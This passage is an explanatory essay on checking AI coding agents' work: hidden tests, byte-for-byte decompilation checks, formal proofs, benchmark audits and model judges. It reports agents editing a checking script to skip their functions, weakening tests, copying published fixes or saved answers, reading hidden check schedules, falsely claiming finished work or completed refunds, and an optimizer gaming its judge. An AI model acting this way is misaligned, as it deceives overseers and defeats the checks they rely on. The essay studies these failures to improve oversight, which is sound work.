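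A separate tester meets the condition that the coding agent cannot alter the check, but only partly meets the condition that the expected results come from an outside source. A model derives those results from the request, so both agents may misread the request in the same way unless it includes a worked example.

### Rebuilding a game against the original

A project to rebuild the source code of the 2009 video game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* shows how much difference an outside reference can make. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes the three-month project, which Heumann ran with several collaborators. They aimed to produce readable C++ code that behaved exactly like the original game.

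During the first month, three agents rewrote functions covering about 80% of the game while a fourth reviewed their work. Much of the code was wrong, but the team believed that its quality was high because it was easy to read and the game started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The agents had invented some logic and removed other logic as unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory reads with lookups that were orders of magnitude slower.

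The reviewer had the original game to compare with, but no definition of an acceptable difference, partly because the team also wanted to modernize the code. The reviewer was a separate agent, but when a worker agent left a comment justifying a deviation, the reviewer tended to accept the explanation without checking the original.

The team then postponed modernization and added an automatic check. According to CodeReport Global, the check compiled each rebuilt function with the original game's tools and compared the result with the original program byte by byte. Addresses that could legitimately differ had to refer to the same item. Two functions that match this way behave identically on every input, so a pass certifies the function in the strict sense, with the original game as the specification.

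The agents soon found ways around the check. Some pasted in low-level machine instructions, which would match the original without being readable C++. Others tried to edit the checking script so it would skip their functions. The team moved the check to a separate system and added a way to detect changes to the script.

Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* (2026) reports that the agents eventually rebuilt 99% of the game's functions, and that 83% matched the original exactly. Heumann said the game was fully playable. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) attributes the recent success of such projects partly to this kind of check, which agents can run for hours without a person grading their work.

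The team also narrowed its goal, and the project grew to 17 agents, so the check was not the only change. The comparison can reject correct code, because a compiler may produce different bytes from source code that does the same thing as the original. Some of the 16% of functions that the agents rebuilt without a match may therefore be correct. A perfect match also reproduces the original's bugs and security holes, which the team had at first hoped to fix.

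An earlier project shows how an unattended loop behaves when the agent cannot pass such a check. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis describes having Claude rebuild functions from the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2*. If a function matched the original, Claude saved it to the project. After about ten attempts without progress, it was supposed to add the function to a list of difficult ones and move on, though it sometimes kept trying. Lewis's later post, *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* (2026), reports that the matched share of the code rose from about 25% to 58%, then to around 75%, where progress stalled. The check kept the loop from accepting the remaining functions as finished, though it could not help Claude solve them.

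## What hidden tests and formal proofs leave open

A byte-for-byte comparison works only when the agent is rebuilding an existing program. For other work, the strongest checks are usually developers' hidden tests and formal proofs. Hidden tests can meet all four conditions for a grounded check, and most of the experiments described so far used them to decide which code was correct. But hidden tests also sometimes give wrong results, and several audits have measured how often.

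### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared hidden tests with manual review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. The researchers then reviewed 15 submissions for faults in core functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other quality problems. They judged that none was ready to merge.

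Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the developers' tests. One of those four had a fault in its core functionality, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average. Four submissions is a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, the developers who decide what to merge.

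METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), addressed both problems. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models and 47 human fixes that their projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

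A rejected patch may still be correct. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, but others only had poor style. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human contributors. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, grades solutions by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 projects listed what would stop them from merging a solution to each task. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks, and newer models have since scored higher. Some of the criteria go beyond correctness. In one task, Opus printed the first line of a long warning with the new function and the remaining lines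 the old way. The output was identical, but the solution failed because a later change to the function could separate the lines. FrontierCode also relies partly on a model judge, which grades code quality.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) compared passing patches from three agents of the time with the developers' own fixes to find out how often hidden tests accept wrong code. SWE-bench Verified ran only the test files that the developers had changed along with the fix. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

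They then had a model write tests that gave different results on the agent's patch and the developers' fix. The model found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. In one case, a mathematics library wrongly rejected coordinates as imaginary when a certain setting was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever that setting was off, so the library then accepted imaginary coordinates.

A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix may still be correct. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and found 22 definitely wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, even though they had a specific input and could see both results. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

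*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, found more errors. It used a model to add tests for code that the existing tests never ran. The model also wrote plausible wrong patches that still passed, and then wrote tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

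Some of those rejections are debatable. One task changes how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed without the conversion. The added test rejects those patches by using a non-text password, which the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that depended on details of the developers' fix, but the 20% may still include some correct patches.

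### Tests that reject correct patches

One of the main reasons OpenAI gave for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was that its tests demanded details missing from the task descriptions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. The tests enforced a particular implementation in 35.5% of the tasks and checked behaviour that the description left out in 18.8%. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue does not include that name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.

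OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the developers' fix or details of the task text for some tasks. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` has an advantage unrelated to skill, so a rising score may partly reflect memorization.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because they were hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated the overall rate by having two model judges compare each task's description with its tests. The judges flagged overly strict tests in 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. On 206 tasks whose status was already known, the judges flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the others. So models can be quite good at judging tests against a written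 description, though they are much worse at judging finished code.

One of the two judges, Claude Opus 5.5, then loosened the strict requirements, and 61% of the 2,186 failed patches on flagged tasks passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because a looser test can also accept incorrect code. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed them passed.

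METR's maintainers saw few cases of tests rejecting correct code. They reviewed patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. But they could also turn down a patch for its style, so their reviews may have missed some correct code that the tests rejected.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) sets a higher standard of evidence for claiming that a test is too strict. An agent must write a patch that follows the description but differs from the developers' fix in the disputed detail, then show that the test rejects it. Asking a model reviewer for an input that makes the code fail applies the same standard.

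OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) repairs or drops 480 of the 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work. After each correction to a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its fix had to solve the task from the new instructions and pass the hidden tests.

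Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, but that doesn't mean 99.4% of its code is correct. Dan and colleagues dropped 33 tasks because the tests were inadequate. In one, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass. The team found these tasks by inspection, without writing new tests, so it may have missed others.

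### A rough score for hidden tests

These audits allow a rough comparison with the judges and self-written tests. The 30 agents that Yu and colleagues studied made 15,000 attempts at the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of those attempts, 11,041 passed the original tests and 8,857 also passed the stronger ones. Suppose the stronger tests are always right and every attempt that failed the original tests was wrong. Then 6,143 attempts were wrong, and the original tests accepted 2,184 of them, or 36%. They accepted all the correct attempts, so J is 0.64.

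The original tests also rejected some correct patches. If Aggarwal and Hu's 30 agents were similar, and every patch that passed the loosened tests was correct, then about 1,330 of the failed attempts were correct. In that case, the original tests accepted 87% of correct attempts and 45% of wrong ones, and J, the difference between those two rates, falls to about 0.4.

| | Wrong code accepted | Correct code accepted | J |
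|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only false acceptances | 36% | 100% | 0.64 |
| Counting both kinds of error | 45% | 87% | about 0.4 |

For comparison, J was 0.15 for Claude Opus 5.5 as a reviewer and about 0.07 for the agents' own final tests in FeatureArc. The comparison is crude because the tasks differ and both figures depend on hidden tests as the standard. Still, the hidden tests score much higher, even when the errors found by the audits are counted against them in both directions. But they don't certify a patch, because on either calculation about one passing patch in five is wrong.

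### Passing without doing the task

An agent rewarded for passing tests may write code that passes them without completing the task. Hiding the tests makes this harder but does not rule it out. While preparing the new version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the published fix for 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked its access to the source, it still solved only 237 of those tasks.

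The copied fixes were the developers' own, so the code was probably fine. But a team can't use those passes to estimate how often its agent will be right on new work, where nobody has published the answer.

The risk is greater when an agent can write or change the tests that grade it. *TensorBench* (2026) has no independent hidden tests, and it reports cases where agents weakened existing tests or added tests that could not fail. It treats its pass rates as upper limits on the share of tasks that agents completed.

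### What a proof establishes

Dijkstra's remark that testing can never show the absence of bugs also applies to hidden tests. A formal proof avoids this limit. Someone writes the specification as a precise mathematical statement about the program, and a person or a model writes a proof of it. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step. If the checker accepts the proof, the statement holds for every input, including those nobody thought to try.

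A reliable checker accepts only valid proofs, however they were found, so a model can try a hundred bad proofs of a fixed statement before a good one without raising the risk of false acceptance. That risk does grow when a model retries code until a model judge accepts it.

A formal proof's guarantee depends on the checker being right. Lean, a language for writing mathematics and programs, checks every proof with a small core, so people have less code to examine. Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, relies on a larger automatic solver.

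The guarantee also extends only to what the proof covers. A proof about a program's source code usually assumes that the compiler, operating system and hardware work correctly. It may treat whole numbers as unlimited when the running program stores them in a fixed amount of space. A bill splitter that has been proved correct will still produce wrong bills if the app passes it the number of guests instead of the number of payers.

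### Proving that version B is correct

Even with a perfect checker and no surrounding code, the statement itself may be wrong or incomplete. Suppose the specification for the bill splitter requires that, for one or more payers and a total of zero or more, it returns one share per payer, the shares add up to the total, and no two shares differ by more than a cent. These conditions look reasonable, and they rule out version A, which loses a cent.

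Version B meets all three. If dividing the total by n gives q with remainder r, version B charges the first n − r payers q cents and the last r payers q + 1. The sum is

(n − r)q + r(q + 1) = nq + r,

which is the total, and the shares differ by at most a cent. This is a valid proof, and a checker would rightly accept it. Version B still charges the extra cents to the wrong people, because the statement never mentions who should pay them.

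A fourth condition, that no share may exceed the one before it, closes the gap. The table also includes version D, which gives every leftover cent to the first payer:

| Condition, for every total and number of payers | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share per payer | true | true | true | true |
| Shares add up to the total | false | true | true | true |
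| No two shares differ by more than a cent | true | true | true | false |
| No share exceeds the one before it | true | false | true | true |

Together, the four conditions allow only one answer. The last two mean that the list must be k shares of a + 1 cents followed by n − k shares of a cents, where k is less than n. These add up to na + k. Division with remainder has only one result, so a must be q and k must be r, which is what version C returns.

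But someone has to know that the fourth condition belongs there. An agent could write it backwards, as can also happen with a property test, and then prove that version B is correct. A formal statement has the same oracle problem as a test's expected result, because the proof checker compares the program with the statement and nothing compares the statement with the request.

### A verified compiler under random testing

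CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, is a well-known test of how useful a proof is in practice. It comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation of source code into processor instructions preserves the program's behaviour.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers with randomly generated C programs and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. But they write that in CompCert "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent" (quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs*, 2019). The middle end is the part of a compiler that transforms and optimizes the program. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which their tool could find no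 wrong code, after about six years of processor time.

CompCert's proof evidently removed a class of bugs that ordinary testing had left in every other compiler. But the researchers also found wrong-code bugs in CompCert, which its developers then fixed. The proof did not cover the whole compiler at the time, and random testing was a good way to check the rest.

### Models that write the code, the statement and the proof

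Formal proof used to be too laborious for most software, but models are changing that. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that the code met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny programs, the best model's success rate had risen from 68% to 89% in just over a year. Models have since become much better at formal proof.

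All these tasks came with a specification. A loop usually starts with a request in ordinary language, so the agent has to write the formal specification too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that on 189 programming tasks in Lean, OpenAI's o3, now an old model, wrote correct code for 72.6%, wrote a correct specification for 52.3%, and completed a proof for 4.9%.

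The low proof rate is less worrying than a wrong specification, because a missing proof is obvious, while a wrong specification may go unnoticed. A model that is better at proofs will also be better at proving code correct against a wrong specification. According to the same paper, agents can game benchmarks of verified code using weak specifications unless someone checks how much the specifications demand. In an extreme case, the specification only requires the splitter to return a list, which is easy to prove and nearly worthless.

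### Gaps that the agent did not choose

Hidden tests and proofs can't fully guarantee correctness either, but their gaps have different causes from those of a model judge or self-written tests. If an agent misreads "the first payers" and writes version B, its own tests will probably share the misreading. The developers' hidden tests might also miss version B, for example if they only split bills that divide evenly. But the developers chose those cases without knowing how the agent would read the rule, so the agent's misreading doesn't make their tests weaker.

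Hidden tests reduce shared errors but don't eliminate them, because people and agents can still overlook the same things. For example, the Django developers didn't test a password that wasn't text, and 25 patches failed to handle one.

A proof has this advantage only if someone other than the agent supplies the statement, or at least reads it carefully. The agent can safely write the code and the proof, since the checker will catch mistakes in either. For the bill splitter, a person then has to compare four short conditions with the request, and the condition that determines who pays the extra cent is a single line.

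## Building on unchecked work, and who should have the final say

Few unattended loops have hidden tests or a proof to rely on, so some wrong code gets through, and the agent builds on it in the next request. Suppose a loop accepts version A of the bill splitter, which loses a cent when it splits 1000 among 3. The next request is to mark a bill as paid once the payments add up to the total. With version A, the payments for this bill are always a cent short, so the agent may add a rule that a bill one cent short also counts as paid. A later request is to export the payments to the accounts, which then don't balance, so a fault in one function now affects three features.

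### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta built the BOBA benchmark to measure this effect. They turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each, in the order of the developers' own changes. The agent gets each request in a new conversation and works on the code as it left it after the previous request. After each submission, the researchers run the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, but never tell the agent the results. A chain counts as completed if the final code passes every hidden test. Ten agents attempted each chain eight times.

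They completed 51% of chains on average, from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. The agent got every request right the first time, without ever breaking a test that had passed, in only 39% of attempts.

The same agents completed about 95% of requests when they handled each one separately, on code known to be correct. Dijkstra's formula for a program with many components explains most of the drop. At 95% per request, an agent would get 20 in a row right 36% of the time, which is close to 39%. The 51% is higher because agents sometimes repaired an old mistake before the end of the chain. But depending on the agent, only 14% to 33% of failed tests ever passed again.

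Inside the chains, the agents completed only 66% to 84% of requests, but this figure isn't comparable to the 95%, because a request inside a chain counts as completed only if the tests for earlier requests pass too. In a chain of 20 requests, an agent that gets only request 5 wrong and never repairs it gets credit for 4, although it did 19 correctly. In the agents' first attempts, 73% of requests ended with no failing tests, and another 18% failed only because of an older mistake. The agent introduced a new failure in about 9%.

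### How one mistake leads to others

Agents' code might be hard to build on even when it is correct. To test this, the researchers prepared two versions of the same project, one with the developers' earlier changes and one with the agent's. The agent retried each change until it passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, success on the next request was about 1 percentage point lower on the agent's code, and the largest gap was under 4 points. The comparison leaves out cases where the agent never got the earlier requests right, so it probably over-represents easier projects.

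Code with undetected failures is a much worse foundation. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, 92.2% when one was, and 61.1% when three or more were. Part of this drop occurs because difficult projects produce both the earlier failures and the later ones. The researchers therefore took requests that came straight after an undetected mistake and had three models attempt them again from the developers' code. This is how often each model failed the new request's own tests:

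| Model | Starting from the developers' code | Starting from its own code with a mistake in it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Fable 5 could be chance, but the other two are too large for that. FeatureArc showed a similar pattern, with agents far less likely to succeed after a failed stage.

Agents also broke their own correct work. In a library for command-line programs, request 8 was for three annotations that turn a function into a command, and GPT-5.6 implemented them correctly. Request 9, in a new conversation, was for a way to combine all three on one function. GPT-5.6 checked the project's history for earlier behaviour to preserve. It found that the annotations were "only just added in the latest commit", which was its own commit from request 8, and concluded that there was nothing to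 preserve. It redesigned them and submitted the work after 41 tests passed. The new feature worked, but two of the annotations no longer worked on their own, and they stayed broken until the end of the chain.

Different agents tended to fail on the same requests. When two agents both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 45% of the time, compared with the 5% expected if the positions were independent. Handing the next request to a different agent would therefore prevent fewer mistakes than it would if agents failed independently.

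### What one message from outside is worth

In a second experiment, if the code failed any test for the current or an earlier request, the researchers gave the agent the current request again in a new conversation. They told it that external verification had failed, but not what the fault was. The agent had one chance to repair the code before the next request arrived.

This raised average completion from 51% to 59%. These are the results for six of the ten agents, with one attempt at each chain under each condition:

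| Agent | Chains completed without the message | Chains completed with it | Chains where a passing test broke, without the message | Chains where a passing test broke, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 69.6% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
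| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |

For seven of the ten agents, the gain in completed chains was too large to be chance. But the share of chains in which the agent broke working behaviour also rose for every agent, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the new conversation, in which the agent must relearn how the code works before repairing it. The repair rounds also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain.

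In related runs, the researchers used a single conversation for the whole chain. After one message, five models repaired 29% to 45% of their mistakes. The next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Mistakes that are easy to repair may also do less damage, so the repair may not explain the whole difference. Restarting the conversation on the broken code without the message did not help, which suggests that the agents needed the information and not just a fresh start.

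Naming the failing tests worked better than repeating that something was wrong. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired the mistake about 30% of the time when told only that something was wrong, and about 47% of the time when told which tests had failed. Repeating the bare message took about three rounds to match that, and more than 40% of the mistakes remained after eight rounds. The advantage of naming the tests was larger when the repair took place in a new conversation. Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its mistakes when it knew which tests had failed, compared with 17% after one bare message and 29% after four. However, it also made larger changes, and 12% of its rounds with named tests broke something that had worked, compared with 7% of rounds with the bare message.

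The gains also depend on how many mistakes the check notices. Suppose an agent gets each request right with probability 0.95, a check catches a share c of its mistakes, and the agent repairs a share r of those. If mistakes are independent and the check never objects to correct work, the chance that all 20 requests end up correct is

(1 − 0.05(1 − cr))²⁰.

With no check, this is 36%. With a check that catches every error and an agent that repairs 40% of the errors reported to it, it is 54%. But Opus 5.5, the best reviewer in the BOBA review experiment, accepted 77% of wrong implementations, so c is at most 0.23. At the same repair rate, that gives about 39%, which loses most of the benefit.

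### When the check objects to correct work

A real check will also raise false alarms. The researchers simulated this on 100 chains by rejecting some correct submissions at random, again with one conversation per chain:

| Outside check | Chains completed by GPT-5.6 | Chains completed by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| No false alarms | 60% | 64% |
| Rejects 1 correct submission in 10 | 58% | 64% |
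| Rejects 1 correct submission in 2 | 47% | 53% |

Occasional false alarms did little harm. In about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds, the agent changed the code and the code still passed. But when the check rejected half of all correct work, these rounds used about a third of the model calls, and the small risk of damage in each one added up.

False alarms did more harm in new conversations. Opus 5.5 completed 67 of the 100 chains when the simulated check rejected half of its correct submissions, compared with 76 when there were no false alarms and 69 when there was no check. A strict model judge could easily raise this many false alarms. GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of the correct implementations it reviewed and, unlike the simulated check, also missed many of the wrong ones.

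The researchers had to rerun the false-alarm experiment because they had left the schedule of false alarms in a folder that the agents could open. In the first run, GPT-5.6 read at least one of the files in 13% to 19% of attempts. A loop that keeps its checking records in the agent's workspace could have the same problem.

The hidden tests triggered every genuine alarm in these experiments, so the gains are close to the most that a one-sentence warning could achieve. A team without such tests should expect smaller gains. All the projects were in Python, and most were small, with a median of about 420 lines at the start. Not every request depended on the one before. Models wrote and audited the specifications, and no human review of them is available yet.

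The benchmark is also harsher than a well-tested project in one respect, because it keeps the hidden tests for finished requests out of the project. Developers normally keep such tests where an agent can run them. When the researchers left these tests in the project, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with usable data.

### Agents that report success

A loop that stops when the agent says it is finished relies on the agent to notice unfinished work and admit it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether agents admit it by asking 12 current models, most of them in their own companies' tools, to review a set of files and report what they had covered. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left out at least one file, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as covering it. About 80%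 of the reports on these incomplete reviews were misleading. Most of these explicitly claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the omitted files. Agents that falsely claimed to have covered everything missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

The experiment shows that an agent's closing report can be unreliable even about something as simple as which files the agent read. A program can check this against the agent's record of commands, which is how the researchers did it. The experiment doesn't show how often finished code is wrong, because it measured whether agents did the work they reported.

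*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines what agents reported after they had failed. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, the agent claimed success in almost half of its failed runs. For example, it might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. In telecom support, where the simulated customer could also check the result, the agent claimed success in only 3% of failed runs. The three settings differ in other ways, so the customer's check may not fully explain the lower rate.

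Advani also studied coding agents that operate apps such as email and payments. The agents reported success in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs in which they reported a status. They used older models such as GPT-4o. The percentages are shares of failed runs, not of all runs.

Model judges did little to catch these false reports. Five of them rated the customer-service conversations, and Advani measured how often each judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and no judge exceeded 65%, even with the full task specification. The judges were more likely to call a task complete if the agent's closing message sounded confident, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Claude Code's `/goal` evaluator reads the agent's messages too, but it also sees the output of the agent's commands.

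A simple classifier based on word counts reached 83% on tasks it had not seen. It must be trained on labelled examples from the same setting. Advani recommends using such classifiers to decide which runs to examine, not to give a final verdict.

### A loop that exploited its own scoring

An agent that keeps revising its work until a judge accepts it is also searching for whatever the judge will accept. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on a company that ran such searches for months. In each search, one model repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions, and the system kept the version with the best score. Most of the work was reviewing contracts, and some was judging code quality.

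In one case, the loop was improving a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's answers then lacked the required ratings, and the scoring program silently filled in a 3 for each. These 3s were closer on average to the human ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The average error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop chose the broken version.

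In another case, a data error had labelled some contracts as compliant even though they lacked tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, which lowered its score, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. A third optimizer filled the agent's explanations with terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23% to 80%, but the agent was no better at finding problems.

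Some agents also found saved answers in their workspace and passed all 47 cases in one test set. One of these agents passed 68% in a sealed environment. The researchers noticed the copying because one of the 47 cases had a faulty expected answer that no honest analysis would produce. They now plant such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score suggests the agent copied the answers.

Wahi concludes that a judge should be an adviser. In the new design, a change first has to pass mechanical checks, such as a limit on its size and a test that the output still has the right format. A model reviewer then has to approve the change, but it cannot overrule a mechanical rejection. Finally, the loop measures the pass rate again and undoes the change if the rate has dropped.

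Calling the reviewer an adviser slightly understates its role, because its rejection also blocks a change, after up to three attempts. Its approval alone is never enough to accept a change. This is a sensible way to limit false acceptances in a coding loop, though the reviewer can still waste time by rejecting correct work.

In about 50 rounds, the checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these made results worse after the model reviewer had approved them, including one that cut a pass rate from 89% to 33%. The count also includes the placeholder case, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. Wahi did not run the same tasks with and without the new design, so the report cannot show how much it helped. The test sets were small, all the models came from one family, and outsiders cannot rerun the system.

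Wahi admits that the reviewer is also a model judge, with the same weaknesses as the ones it replaced, and that it reads text "written to be persuasive to it". Because the optimizer has access to earlier objections, a change accepted on the third attempt may just be better at persuading the reviewer. In the two sets of contract tasks with free-form answers, a model judge also decides whether each answer passes, so the loop's final comparison of pass rates, though mechanical, still depends on a judge's verdicts.

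### Leaving the agent no room to do badly

John Regehr, a computer scientist who builds tools for testing compilers, wants to rely on automatic checks as far as possible. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026), he argues that we can't trust a model to do well on anything it is free to do badly, so we should give the agent a program that checks each property that matters.

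One of Regehr's examples is a C compiler that Claude wrote. It passed a large set of demanding tests but still had 34 bugs that made it produce wrong code. Regehr believes these bugs would not have survived if the agent had also tested the compiler with programs from random generators such as Csmith. A generator is a stronger check than a fixed list of tests because it can supply far more cases.

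He also recommends pairing checks so that each rules out an easy way to pass the other. He had Codex write functions that predict which bits of a result a compiler can know in advance. If Codex had checked only that the predictions were correct, a function that predicted nothing would have passed. If it had checked only how many bits were predicted, a function could have scored well by guessing. When Codex could measure both, it produced better functions than any Regehr had seen in a real compiler or in his own group's research. Two of the bill splitter's properties, the sum and the order of the shares, complement each other in a similar way.

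These are one expert's experiences from March 2026, not a controlled comparison. Regehr calls zero freedom an aspiration and lists things he doesn't know how to check automatically, including good architecture, needless complexity, interface polish and many security faults. He has also seen agents leave out inconvenient benchmarks and write code that recognizes specific test cases. He advises watching an agent use its tools successfully several times before starting a long run.

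His list is also the best argument for keeping a model reviewer. Wahi defends using one because no mechanical rule can determine whether a new instruction expresses a general principle or merely records one case. Nor can a rule determine whether code is readable or an error message is helpful. When nobody can write a test for a requirement, a model reviewer may be the only check that can keep up with an agent.

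The reviewer can still judge code badly. In one of Wahi's examples, a judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness even though it never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. A human expert gave it 1. Four rewrites of the scoring guide did not make the judge agree with the reference scores more often. Requiring the judge to explain its reasons before scoring raised exact agreement from 43% to 52% on 54 codebases, but a model had supplied most of the reference scores.

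### What each stopping rule lets through

| Who or what decides that the work is done | Wrong work that gets through | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Work it never did, and mistakes its own tests miss | Drafts that someone will examine before using |
| A judge that reads the transcript | Wrong code with passing tests, and claims that nothing in the transcript contradicts | Long tasks with an end result that the agent can display |
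| A judge that reruns the checks | Faults that neither the checks nor its own reading reveal | Requirements without a test, in work that is easy to undo |
| A script | Anything its tests don't cover, or anything at all if the agent can edit them | Bug fixes, migrations and other work with expected results from outside |
| A person | Faults the person doesn't look for or has no time to find | Unclear requirements, and changes that are costly or impossible to undo |

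A judge that reads the transcript is more reliable than the agent's word mainly because it can catch visibly unfinished work, such as tests that were never run. If it can rerun the checks, it no longer depends on the agent's account of the results. But BOBA's reviewers could run code too, and most of them still accepted the great majority of wrong implementations. This kind of judge is therefore a useful addition when mistakes do little harm, but too weak to decide alone when mistakes are serious.

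A script is better for most work that has a trustworthy source of expected results. The loop should keep the tests out of the agent's reach and run the script after every request instead of once at the end, because agents seldom repair old mistakes and each mistake makes the next request more likely to fail. When the code fails a test, the script should show the agent the failing case, since agents made far fewer repairs when told only that their code had been rejected.

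A person can notice that a passing result makes no sense, as happened with the placeholder. But an agent that works overnight can produce more code than anyone will read carefully in the morning, and Cuadron and Gupta cite studies in which teams are already reviewing agents' work less thoroughly. The person's time is often better used settling unclear requirements beforehand and reviewing only the parts where an error would be serious, such as code that moves money, deletes data or controls access.

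These rules can be combined, and running the mechanical checks first can save computation. In Wahi's largest run, the models that diagnosed, wrote and reviewed a change used about 15,000 tokens, while evaluating it on the full test set used about 45 million. A simple format or size check uses almost no computation and can stop a bad change before it is reviewed or evaluated.

For the bill splitter, a script could check after every request that 1000 split among 3 still gives 334, 333, 333, and that the four conditions hold for a wide range of totals. A model reviewer could look for anything the script misses and block the work if it can name an input that makes the code fail. Neither can settle what the function should do with a refund, because the request doesn't mention refunds. A person has to decide that before the agent builds the refund feature, so that the agent doesn't have to guess.
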